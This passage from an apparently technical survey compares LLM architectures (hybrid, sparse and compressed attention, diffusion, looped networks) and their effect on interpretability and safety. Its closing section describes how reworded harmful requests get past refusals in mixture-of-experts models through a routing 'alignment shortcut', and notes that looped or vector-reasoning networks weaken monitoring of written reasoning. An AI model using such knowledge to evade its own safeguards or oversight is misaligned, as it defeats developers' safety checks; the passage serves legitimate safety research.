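The merged model's small wins don't prove that tasks help one another. Xiaomi's standard method adds rewards for correct answers to the signal from the teachers, so the student may have outperformed them because of the extra training. Many of the differences are also less than a point and could easily be due to chance. Even so, the merged model needs the memory of one network instead of several, which matters far more to most customers than a point on SWE-bench Verified.

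The same figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's teachers and Kimi K3's nine teachers would show whether the pattern holds in much larger models, if they were reported by domain and averaged over repeated runs. A full test would also need specialists trained as finished products. A developer stops training a teacher when it is good enough to learn from, but a company selling a web-research model would keep training it, using the computation that Xiaomi put into merging instead.

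## Whether the experimental designs hold up at scale

Several developers have put new attention designs into models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Published diffusion models are smaller, and looped networks are smaller still. A large model that works well shows that its design is usable at that size. But as with sparse networks, few developers have trained the matched second model needed to tell whether the design reduces quality. Most of the results come from the developers themselves.

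### The weakness of a fixed-size state

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proved that a network with a fixed-size state can't copy arbitrarily long texts exactly. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, so it can distinguish at most 2^b texts. In Kimi K3, one head's matrix of 16,384 numbers holds 262,144 bits if each number takes 16 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so the head could store at most about 15,400 such tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable and a network has many heads, so the limit for real documents is higher. But overlapping keys start to interfere with each other long before the matrix reaches that limit.

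The same team found that pretrained transformers were far better than Mamba models at copying text and looking up numbers in a phone book. Also in 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained several networks with 8 billion parameters on the same data. Pure Mamba networks kept up with the transformer on many tests but fell behind when they had to copy from the prompt or learn from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers did at least as well as the transformer on standard tests. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still describes purely linear networks as weaker on long texts and exact recall, so the practical question is whether hybrids avoid the problem.

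### Controlled tests of hybrids

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) claims that a hybrid of linear and full attention can outperform full attention alone in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The model had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. At equal compute, three linear-attention (KDA) layers for each full-attention layer worked best, and a one-to-one ratio was close behind.

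*Does the Mixer Matter?* (Kirouane, 2026) tested similar designs on tiny Greek and English models. Compared with full attention, the one-to-one hybrid lowered the loss by 0.010 on Greek and 0.014 on English, while the three-to-one hybrid made no consistent difference. Replacing the dense feed-forward layers with sixteen experts lowered the loss more, by about 0.08 on Greek and 0.11 on English. A network with no attention layers had a higher loss than full attention, by about 0.10 on Greek and 0.06 on English, though Kirouane trained it only once.

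KDA also beat the older Gated DeltaNet in every pair of runs. But the two versions had different output gates, and changing the gate alone had an effect just as large. The networks all had at most 124 million active parameters and processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the runs couldn't test recall from a long document.

Average loss is a poor measure of recall. Suppose one token in 2,000 depends on an exact detail from much earlier, and a hybrid gives the right token a probability of 1% where full attention gives 99%. The hybrid's loss on that token is higher by ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, but its average loss rises by only 0.002. That increase is well below the differences Kirouane measured, even though a user who needed the detail would get a wrong answer.

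Lan and colleagues make a similar point about choosing which layers keep full attention when a developer converts a finished transformer into a hybrid. Keeping nine of 36 layers allows about 94 million choices. They hide random passkeys in long documents, give every layer both a full and a linear version of attention, train one gate per layer to set the mixture, and keep full attention where the gates are highest. Judging each layer separately can go wrong because two layers may do the same job, in which case only losing both does harm. A converted hybrid may therefore fail because its full-attention layers are in the wrong places, even if it has the right number of them.

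### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted linear attention early and then gave it up. *MiniMax-01* describes its early 2025 model, a hybrid with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. MiniMax used full attention for M2, released later that year. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active per token.

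MiniMax explained the change in *No Free Lunch* (2025), published by LMSYS. In small experiments, its hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests, but larger hybrids did clearly worse on multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. MiniMax gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was. It also warns that a new test for such a weakness may not predict real performance in a larger model.

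MiniMax had engineering reasons too. In theory, linear attention uses less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but the chips spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. The fixed-size state was also more sensitive to rounding than an ordinary cache, and reusing earlier computation was difficult. Better software may reduce these problems, but it wouldn't restore information that the state had lost.

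During M2's training, MiniMax also tried combining full attention with sliding windows, which limit each token to attending to recent text. It varied the proportion of each, their placement and the way the network encodes position, and continued training for hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Every version did very badly on agent tasks and difficult long texts. Other developers, including OpenAI in gpt-oss, use sliding windows successfully, so the failure may have come from converting a partly trained network rather than from the windows.

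The reversal is weaker evidence against Kimi K3's design than it first appears. MiniMax-01 had seven linear layers for each attention layer, compared with about three in K3. Its linear attention also lacked the correction that lets KDA replace an old value with a new one. Either difference could matter for multi-hop reasoning, but MiniMax's account doesn't separate their effects.

### What MiniMax M3 does instead

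MiniMax moved away from full attention again in 2026, this time to sparse attention instead of the linear attention it had used before. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), M3 has about 428 billion parameters, uses 23 billion per token and has sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. These layers divide the text into blocks of 128 tokens, score the blocks and attend to the 16 with the highest scores, so each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens. Unlike DeepSeek-V4, M3 keeps the original keys and values instead of merging them, and different groups of heads can attend to different blocks.

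In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared sparse attention with full attention by training three matched versions of a mixture of experts. Each had 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and was trained on three trillion tokens. One version used full attention, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text.

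| Test | Full attention | Sparse almost from the start | Switched to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The version trained with sparse attention almost from the start did about as well as the one with full attention, and its loss was nearly identical throughout. It scored 68.4 against 55.6 on VisualWebBench, a test of understanding web pages, but it is hard to explain how reading less of the text would produce that gap. Some of the differences in the table may be chance variation between runs.

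Lai and colleagues then trained the switched model further on long texts. At 128,000 tokens it scored 72.1 on RULER, against 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, another set of long-text tests, it scored 45.9 overall against 46.5, and it lost 2.1 points on tasks that involve ranking and using retrieved documents. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in long-text retrieval remains.

The savings are much clearer. At a million tokens, sparse attention cuts the arithmetic for attention by a factor of 28.4. On Nvidia's H800 chips, it processed prompts 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. In Lai and colleagues' formulas, full attention averages 16,384 × N operations per token in each layer over a text of N tokens. If the scoring vectors have 128 numbers, which reproduces the published ratio, sparse attention takes 512 × N operations to score the earlier text and a fixed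 67 million to read the chosen blocks. At a million tokens, scoring makes up almost nine tenths of sparse attention's arithmetic. Scoring and full attention both grow in proportion to N, so the saving can never exceed 16,384/512, or 32 times.

MiniMax reports that M3 uses a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token at a context length of a million tokens, but it still charges a higher rate for prompts above 512,000 tokens. Its test results provide less evidence of quality at a million tokens than the size of the window might suggest. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, for example, MiniMax discarded the model's history whenever it exceeded 64,000 tokens.

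Lai and colleagues' quality tests also stop at 128,000 tokens, where each token can attend to 2,048 others, or a sixty-fourth of the text. At a million tokens, the same limit covers about one five-hundredth. If matched models with sparse and full attention still scored equally on retrieval and multi-hop reasoning at that length, the case for sparse attention would be strong. A gap that widened with length would suggest that 2,048 tokens are too few.

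### Kimi K3 and the 2.5-fold claim

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest test of linear attention so far. Moonshot reports that it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beats the other models in its comparison. This result is hard to reconcile with any claim that hybrids stop working in large models. We don't know whether K3 would have been better with full attention, because Moonshot has not published such a version.

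*Kimi K3* reports that K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp when it kept its full history in its million-token window. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives its main score as 91.2%, for which Moonshot compacted the history after 300,000 tokens. K3 evidently handled its full history. But some searches may have ended long before the window was full, and a model can search again for a fact it has lost, so this is not a demanding test of exact recall.

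Moonshot also claims that K3's "overall scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of training compute. Commentators sometimes credit linear attention with the whole gain, but Moonshot attributes it to several changes at once:

- KDA in place of most of the attention layers
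- Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of much earlier layers
- a new expert design with greater sparsity
- better training methods and data

Greater sparsity alone probably explains little of the gain. At the rate Moonshot measured for K2, going from a sparsity of 48 to 56 would save only about 4% of the compute. K3's experts also changed in form, and nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of the remaining gain came from that and how much from the other changes. The figure for the gain is about training, so it is little guide to how efficiently K3 reads long texts, which is where linear attention should help most.

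Moonshot could isolate the effect of KDA by using K3's recipe to train models with and without it, at 100 billion parameters or more. Judging by MiniMax's experience, the hybrid would probably fall behind on multi-hop reasoning as the models grow. Equal scores at two or three increasing sizes would be good evidence that KDA and a three-to-one ratio had solved the problem. Moonshot kept the linear layers in its next version, K3.1 Pro.

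### Compressed attention at a million tokens

DeepSeek's savings at a million tokens are among the largest, but they are its own estimates. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its cache, while the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The savings over full attention would be greater, because V3.2 already used sparse attention.

Such a large reduction is possible because attention dominates the computation at this length. V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters alone take about 98 billion operations per token. If its total computation is 27% of V3.2's, V3.2 must need at least 363 billion operations. V3.2's 37 billion active parameters account for only 74 billion of those, which leaves roughly four fifths for attention. This is an approximation because DeepSeek adjusts its count for numerical precision.

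DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens of context, and that the V4-Pro base model does better on long text than V3.2. These results are encouraging for V4-Pro as a product, but they don't isolate the effect of compression, because V4-Pro is also larger than V3.2 and DeepSeek trained it with a different optimiser.

DeepSeek has already changed the design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* drops the heavily compressed layers and uses an improved form of compressed sparse attention almost throughout. The cache in the processor's memory is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's, and the cache that DeepSeek stores for later reuse is about an eighth the size. DeepSeek says that letting prompt tokens skip the upper layers keeps performance comparable, and that storing the cache in four bits reduces quality only marginally. The new model does better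 than V4-Flash overall, but it has nearly twice as many parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, which may hide a small loss from compression.

DeepSeek could measure part of any such loss without training a new model, by letting a finished model select more entries per token and repeating the same tests at a million tokens. If the scores rose, the usual selection must have been missing useful information. Lai and colleagues suggest a larger selection as one way to close the retrieval gap in their own design. The experiment wouldn't detect details lost when the model merges tokens, so DeepSeek would also need a matched model without merging. Outside testers could run the selection experiment themselves, since DeepSeek has released the weights.

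The details of compression still seem unsettled, but DeepSeek has kept the method of selecting what to read through three generations of models, and MiniMax and Moonshot have adopted versions of it. This agreement among three competing developers is some evidence that the method works in practice, although they may all be accepting a similar loss of quality for the same savings.

### Diffusion models against left-to-right models

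Comparing diffusion models with left-to-right models at equal compute is awkward because their training losses don't measure quite the same thing. A left-to-right model's loss is its exact error in predicting the text. A diffusion model's loss is only an upper limit on the equivalent error, so the model may be better than its loss suggests.

In an early comparison of small dense networks, Nie and colleagues found that diffusion improved with compute at about the same rate as left-to-right training but needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the gap were just as large for useful skills, a frontier-sized diffusion model would be prohibitively expensive.

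Results on larger models are more encouraging. Zhu and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, trained a sparse diffusion model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 23.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, this took about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The model comes close to Alibaba's left-to-right Qwen3 of the same size on several tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. It used about 65% as many training tokens and, because the active sizes match, about 65% of the compute. But the teams used different data and the diffusion model trailed on some tests, so the result doesn't establish that diffusion learns more per token.

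To plan that run, Zhu and colleagues measured how to divide a growing compute budget. Given ten times the compute, their sparse diffusion models did best with 3.3 times as many tokens and 3.0 times as much computation per token. Tian and colleagues' figures for sparse left-to-right models are 3.1 and 3.2. The difference is small, and other teams' estimates of token growth for dense diffusion models range from 2.3 to 3.1. Batch size differed more, with a best batch of 3.4 million tokens at 10²⁰ FLOP, against about 1.0 million under a rule from an earlier left-to-right model. This is probably because a diffusion model learns only from the hidden tokens in each batch.

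Larger compute budgets favoured sparser diffusion models, as they do for left-to-right models. But the experiments on dividing the budget stopped at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the final run used about 4,000 times as much compute.

Diffusion may have a clearer advantage when new text runs out. Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in 2025 that diffusion models keep learning from many more repetitions of the same text than left-to-right models do, and eventually overtake them, given enough compute. This is probably because each repetition hides different words, which gives the model a new exercise. The advantage would matter more to a developer with plenty of processors but little text.

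Larger diffusion models exist, including a 100-billion-parameter one that Bie and colleagues converted from a left-to-right model in 2025. Conversion is a practical way to get fast generation, but the converted model owes much of its ability to left-to-right training. A decisive test would be to train both kinds from scratch at that size, with the same text and compute, and report speed and quality together, since a diffusion model can trade one for the other. Equal quality at a lower serving cost would confirm diffusion's advantage, while much lower quality would limit it to jobs where speed matters more.

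### Looped networks

Looped networks have had the smallest trials, and they recover less than half of what separate layers provide. Saunshi and colleagues found that looping recovers roughly 34% to 50% of the gap in perplexity between a small network and an unlooped one that uses as much compute as the loop. Kirouane got a similar result with three runs of each network:

| Network | Parameters | Loss, Greek | Loss, English | Training time (GPU-hours) |
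|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, used once | 54 million | 3.411 | 3.650 | 4.3 |
| The same four layers, used three times | 54 million | 3.302 | 3.534 | 8.8 |
| Twelve separate layers | 114 million | 3.154 | 3.362 | 9.3 |

Looping achieved 42% of the possible reduction in loss on Greek (0.109 out of 0.257) and 40% on English. The looped network's only substantial saving was in stored parameters. It took 95% as long to train as the twelve-layer network, and its KV cache was no smaller because each pass kept its own keys and values.

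Perplexity may understate the benefit of looping. Saunshi and colleagues argue that repeating layers helps more with reasoning than with storing facts, which would make sense if reasoning depends less on the number of parameters than on the number of steps. Geiping and colleagues' 3.5-billion-parameter network also improved on reasoning tests when it ran more loops. Looping is therefore worth testing at 30 billion parameters or more, against an unlooped network with the same compute and training text. If it still recovered only 40% of the gap on reasoning tests, separate layers would be the better choice in a data centre with enough memory to hold them.

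## How architecture affects the study of a model's internals

Loss and benchmark scores measure a model's behaviour only on the inputs tested. A model can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody thought of, so safety researchers also want to understand the computation that produces its behaviour. If they could find the parts of a network that handle deception or refusal, they could examine those parts directly. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, and its difficulty depends partly on the model's architecture.

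### Superposition and the tools for undoing it

The feed-forward step expands a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, each called a neuron. Most neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes the network harder to read than if each neuron stood for one feature, such as "this is legal text". The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions.

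Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, a reading along its direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes both errors. If the first two features are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. This arrangement works as long as features rarely occur together, which is true of most features of text.

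Neurons can be hard to interpret even without superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) point out in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that two features can lie at right angles, and so not interfere, while two neurons each respond to both. Studying a network's neurons can therefore lead to different conclusions than studying the interference between its features.

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network meant to undo the packing. It expands a model's internal vector into a much longer list of features, sets nearly all of them to zero and reconstructs the vector from the rest. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a transcoder instead predicts a feed-forward step's output from its input, so its features describe what the step does. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used transcoders on the dense Llama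 3.1 8B. Each transcoder takes in 4,096 numbers, has 131,072 features and keeps the 128 strongest. A set for all 32 layers would have about 34 billion parameters, four times as many as the model.

Fitting a single set of features to a layer suits a dense model, where one function processes every token and a small change in the input usually causes a small change in the output. A mixture-of-experts layer contains hundreds of functions, and a tiny change in a token's vector can switch the token from one expert to another. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) adapts the method by fitting a separate set of features to each expert and using the model's own router to choose between the sets.

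Interpretability tools can mislead even on dense networks. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders that predict the outputs of several later layers on a toy model whose true computation was known. The transcoders could represent a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones and still match the model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Studying neurons directly also takes less compute, since it needs no extra network.

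### Whether sparse networks are easier to read

There is a good theoretical reason to expect sparse networks to need less superposition than dense ones. A dense layer computes every neuron on every token, so most of the computation for a neuron reserved for a rare feature is wasted. An expert runs only when the router selects it, so its neurons can be reserved for rare features with little wasted computation. A feature also interferes only with other features in the same expert.

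Chaudhari and colleagues tested this on tiny networks that compressed 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then recovered them. One network was dense, and the others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and that number fell towards one as the number of experts grew. But the dense network made smaller errors at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap shrank with more experts. This doesn't fit well with the paper's suggestion that models may become easier to interpret without performing worse. Real mixtures of experts usually have more total parameters than the dense networks they replace, so they may avoid this loss of accuracy.

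The experts weren't always free of superposition. In 100 networks with ten experts each, trained from ordinary random initialization, 461 of the 1,000 experts did not represent a single feature without it. Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture with no superposition, but it needs an expert for every possible combination of active features. With 100 features, of which five can be active at once, that would take about 75 million experts.

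In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied 12 real models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or an element of computer code, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept using 1 to 64 neurons, and compared the best layer of each dense model with the best expert of each sparse one. The probes worked better on the sparse models, especially with a single neuron. They worked better on OLMoE-1B-7B than on the dense OLMo-7B, which stores about as many parameters but uses seven times as many per token. They worked less well on Mixtral 8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, than on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

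However, the method favours sparse models. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They measured accuracy with F1, which penalises both missed examples and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. If nine tenths of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that labels every token as an example scores 0.95.

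A sparse model also has many more experts from which to pick the best. Qwen3-30B-A3B has over 6,000, and with even routing each would get about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, with 78 of those used for testing. The best of 6,000 scores on such small samples is likely to be high partly by luck, and more so in sparser models. A fairer test would score every expert on all the tokens, setting its neurons' activations to zero whenever it didn't run.

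Herbst and colleagues also described whole experts. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it changed the token's vector most, and a language model summarised them in a sentence. A second language model used that sentence to distinguish passages where the expert was active from those where other experts were. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3 handles Iranian provinces and counties. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

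These descriptions cover only the tokens to which an expert responds most strongly. An OLMoE expert processes one token in eight on average, but far fewer tokens close a LaTeX bracket, so closing brackets can't account for most of the tokens an expert processes.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured more of the experts' work in six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They scored each neuron by its total contribution to a set of documents:

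I = ‖w‖ √(Σ (p a)²), summed over all tokens

Here a is the neuron's activation, p is the router's weight for its expert, and w is the vector that the neuron adds to the expert's output. Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% by chance. Even on the same subject, multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks shared only about 35% of the selected neurons, averaged over several selection rates.

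The specialised neurons clustered in certain experts, but those experts were also used for other subjects. For a given domain, the experts with a clear surplus of its neurons made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of the neurons selected for that domain alone. However, those exclusive neurons were only 28% to 40% of all the neurons selected for the domain.

Chaudhari's and Herbst's teams agree that sparsity reduces the mixing of features. Zhou's team had no dense models for comparison, so its results can't confirm this, but they support Herbst's finding that router and experts divide up the work. Herbst's and Zhou's teams disagree over what to study, with Herbst's treating the whole expert as a meaningful unit and Zhou's finding the organisation in neurons spread over many experts with mixed functions. Their methods explain part of this difference, since an expert's 20 peak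 passages tend to share a theme that a count of all important neurons would dilute. The full count matters more for a safety audit, because a dangerous capability may be one of an expert's minor functions.

Other work also suggests that experts are mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced a handful of computations through sparse models and found them concentrated in a few experts. Within an expert, though, features seemed to combine several neurons.

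Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, found a standard mixture harder to read than a dense network, but they studied the entries of the layer's output vector rather than neurons inside the experts. Each entry sums the contributions of all the chosen experts. A language model described each entry from passages where that entry was strongly active. The readability score measures how much better an entry's own description fits it than the descriptions of other entries do.

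| Design | Loss | Readability of output |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 2.417 | 0.523 |

All three designs had 19 layers, were trained on 10 billion tokens and used nearly the same computation per token. In the new design, each of the 768 experts in a layer writes to one output entry, so experts can't write over one another. This made the output much easier to read, but the network achieved only 15% of the standard mixture's improvement in loss. The results are compatible with those of Herbst and colleagues, because experts with clean neurons can still produce a muddled sum. Mankash and colleagues scored only one trained model of each design, so the exact figures may not replicate.

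### What a routing record shows

A mixture of experts can log which experts ran on each token in each layer, and with what weights. A dense network has no such record because all of it runs every time. The record reliably identifies the experts that contributed nothing to a token in a given layer, because the router skipped them. In Kimi K3, the router skips 880 of the 896 routed experts at each step, but an answer of 1,000 tokens still involves about 1.5 million expert selections.

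Routing records show reliably which experts did not contribute to a token, but they are weaker evidence that a selected expert did, because its output may be a vector close to zero. Herbst and colleagues therefore multiplied the router's weight by the length of the expert's output to measure its real effect. Routing records can also make experts look more specialised than they are. In Kimi-VL, many experts that had appeared to handle only images no longer did so when researchers removed the balancing bias.

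The record also leaves out attention and the shared experts. When *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* traced a computation through Gemma 4 26B-A4B, no routed expert in the last five of its 30 layers had enough influence to appear in the result. Either those experts mattered little or the tracing method missed them.

To explain a token's path through a mixture of experts, a researcher needs to know why the router chose it. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) note that ordinary routers don't record how influences on their choices build up across layers. They gave the routers a small shared memory that the experts can't read. Each layer writes to it, and a ledger of these changes gives the memory's exact contribution to any later choice. In two small models, removing that contribution in one layer changed the chosen pair of experts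 in 87.6% and 69.9% of decisions. The ledger doesn't explain the rest of the router's input or what the experts then compute. Javat and Kazakov also found that existing methods could recover related information without changing the network.

A developer who compares only the routing of two versions of a mixture-of-experts model can miss changes inside the experts. Zhou and colleagues compared successive saved versions of OLMoE and picked out 240 cases where the routing hardly moved but the ranking of important neurons changed noticeably. The same pattern held on fresh text in 209 of them.

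### What sparsity makes harder

Large sparse models have far more parts to study. Kimi K3 has more than 80,000 routed experts across its layers. Describing each one in a sentence is feasible, but fitting a set of features for each would be a huge project. A researcher who studies only the experts active on one prompt saves work but learns little about what the others would do on a different prompt.

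Each expert also processes only a small part of any sample. The transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B were trained on 10 billion tokens. Kimi K3 uses one in every 56 of its routed experts for each token, so an average expert would process about 180 million of those tokens. Giving each expert 10 billion would take 560 billion tokens, although a transcoder for a small expert may need less text than one for a whole dense layer. The problem is worse for rare behaviour. In a sample of 2,000 tokens from suspicious conversations, each expert would process about 36 on average, and some would process none.

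Experiments are also harder to interpret in a mixture of experts than in a dense model. Researchers often test whether a feature matters by removing it and seeing how the output changes. In a mixture of experts, removing the feature may cause later routers to select different experts, so the change in output can combine the loss of the feature with the effect of switching experts. Researchers can separate the two by holding the routing fixed, but the network may then use experts that its routers would not have selected.

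### Networks built to be readable

Some researchers design networks to be easier to interpret from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero, whereas almost every weight in a mixture of experts is nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

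The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task after they replaced every other part's activity with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss.

One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer has one neuron that detects an opening mark and another whose activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

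Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a model's behavior on new inputs is better evidence of understanding the circuit than a plausible description of it.

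Single weights are also easier to explain in weight-sparse transformers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule describing where the predictions changed. They then put the weight back only where the rule applied and checked on fresh text whether this restored the original predictions. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed this test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable explanation.

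The main obstacle is compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. One of the team writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that they accept the drawback of having to train a new model in order to get clean circuits.

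*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the model's real computation. A search for the smallest working circuit can find one that does the task but that the full model doesn't rely on. Gao and colleagues showed that removing their circuits badly harms performance, which is evidence that the model does rely on them, but they accept that their test of faithfulness is imperfect.

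Nobody knows how far the method extends beyond quotation marks and brackets. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the Alignment Forum announcement (leogao, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*), asked how it would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model on a narrow subject such as deception, alongside an existing dense model, with learned translations between the two models' layers. In an early trial, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark.

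### Hybrid, diffusion and looped networks

Hybrid networks keep ordinary feed-forward layers or experts, so tools for those parts should still work. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* included Qwen3.5, a hybrid, in its preliminary tracing, but examined the experts and not the linear-attention state. That state is harder to inspect than full attention because it mixes earlier tokens together, while full attention gives each one a separate weight.

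Hybrids also differ internally from ordinary transformers. In both, a few entries in some tokens' vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest. These entries stay roughly constant through most of the middle layers of ordinary transformers, but Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that in hybrids they peak just before each full-attention layer. The pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. In smaller research models, deleting the four largest entries at each peak cut average accuracy by 22% to 64%. An autoencoder for one of those layers would have to reproduce the huge values along with the ordinary features, and settings that suit one layer may not suit the next. Su and colleagues didn't test feature-finding tools, so this is a guess.

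Attention that reads only selected entries can leave a record of what was selected, much as a router does. In a compressed sparse attention layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, researchers can rule out a direct contribution from any entry that the token didn't read. Neither record shows what the model did with the information.

Herbst's, Zhou's and Gao's teams studied models that write from left to right and use each layer once per token. Their results don't show whether the same tools work on diffusion models or looped networks. A diffusion model may use different features when most of the text is hidden than when one word is missing. A looped network has fewer layers to study, but a neuron may have a different function in each round. Researchers could test this by fitting one transcoder to all the rounds of a layer and comparing its errors with those of a separate transcoder for each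 round.

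## How architecture affects safety training, testing and monitoring

Tools for studying a model's internals can't yet establish that a model is safe, so developers rely on training it to refuse harmful requests, testing how often it misbehaves and monitoring the reasoning it writes out. Mixtures of experts complicate training and testing, because a small change in a token's vector can change which experts process it. Looped networks and networks that reason in vectors are more of a problem for monitoring.

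### Where safety training acts in a sparse network

Safety training typically shows a model harmful requests and makes refusals more likely. In a dense network, it adjusts the same parameters that would otherwise produce the harmful answer. In a mixture of experts, the router can also lower the training loss by learning to send harmful requests to experts that already tend to refuse, while the experts that would have complied hardly change. Liang, Wang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). More generally, a sparse model's safeguards can depend on a small share of its experts.

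To find the experts that needed correcting, Liang and colleagues collected pairs of harmful requests with the same intent, one that the model refused and a reworded one that it answered. They gave each expert e a score:

Δ_e = P(e runs | answered version) − P(e runs | refused version)

Each expert's score is the difference between how often it runs on the answered versions and on the refused ones, so an expert that runs 30% of the time on the answered versions and 10% on the refused ones scores 0.2. The remedy alternates between two steps. The first freezes the routers and trains only the highest-scoring experts to refuse. The second freezes the experts and trains the routers to route the reworded requests like the refused ones. Without the second step, the routers can start sending more harmless requests to the retrained experts, which refuse too readily.

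Liang and colleagues tested for the shortcut by recording how the original model routed each prompt and forcing the trained models to use the same routing. The table shows how often OLMoE, a small sparse model, responded harmlessly to three sets of reworded requests.

| Set | Original model | All parameters trained | Same, with original routing | Remedy | Same, with original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
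| 1 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

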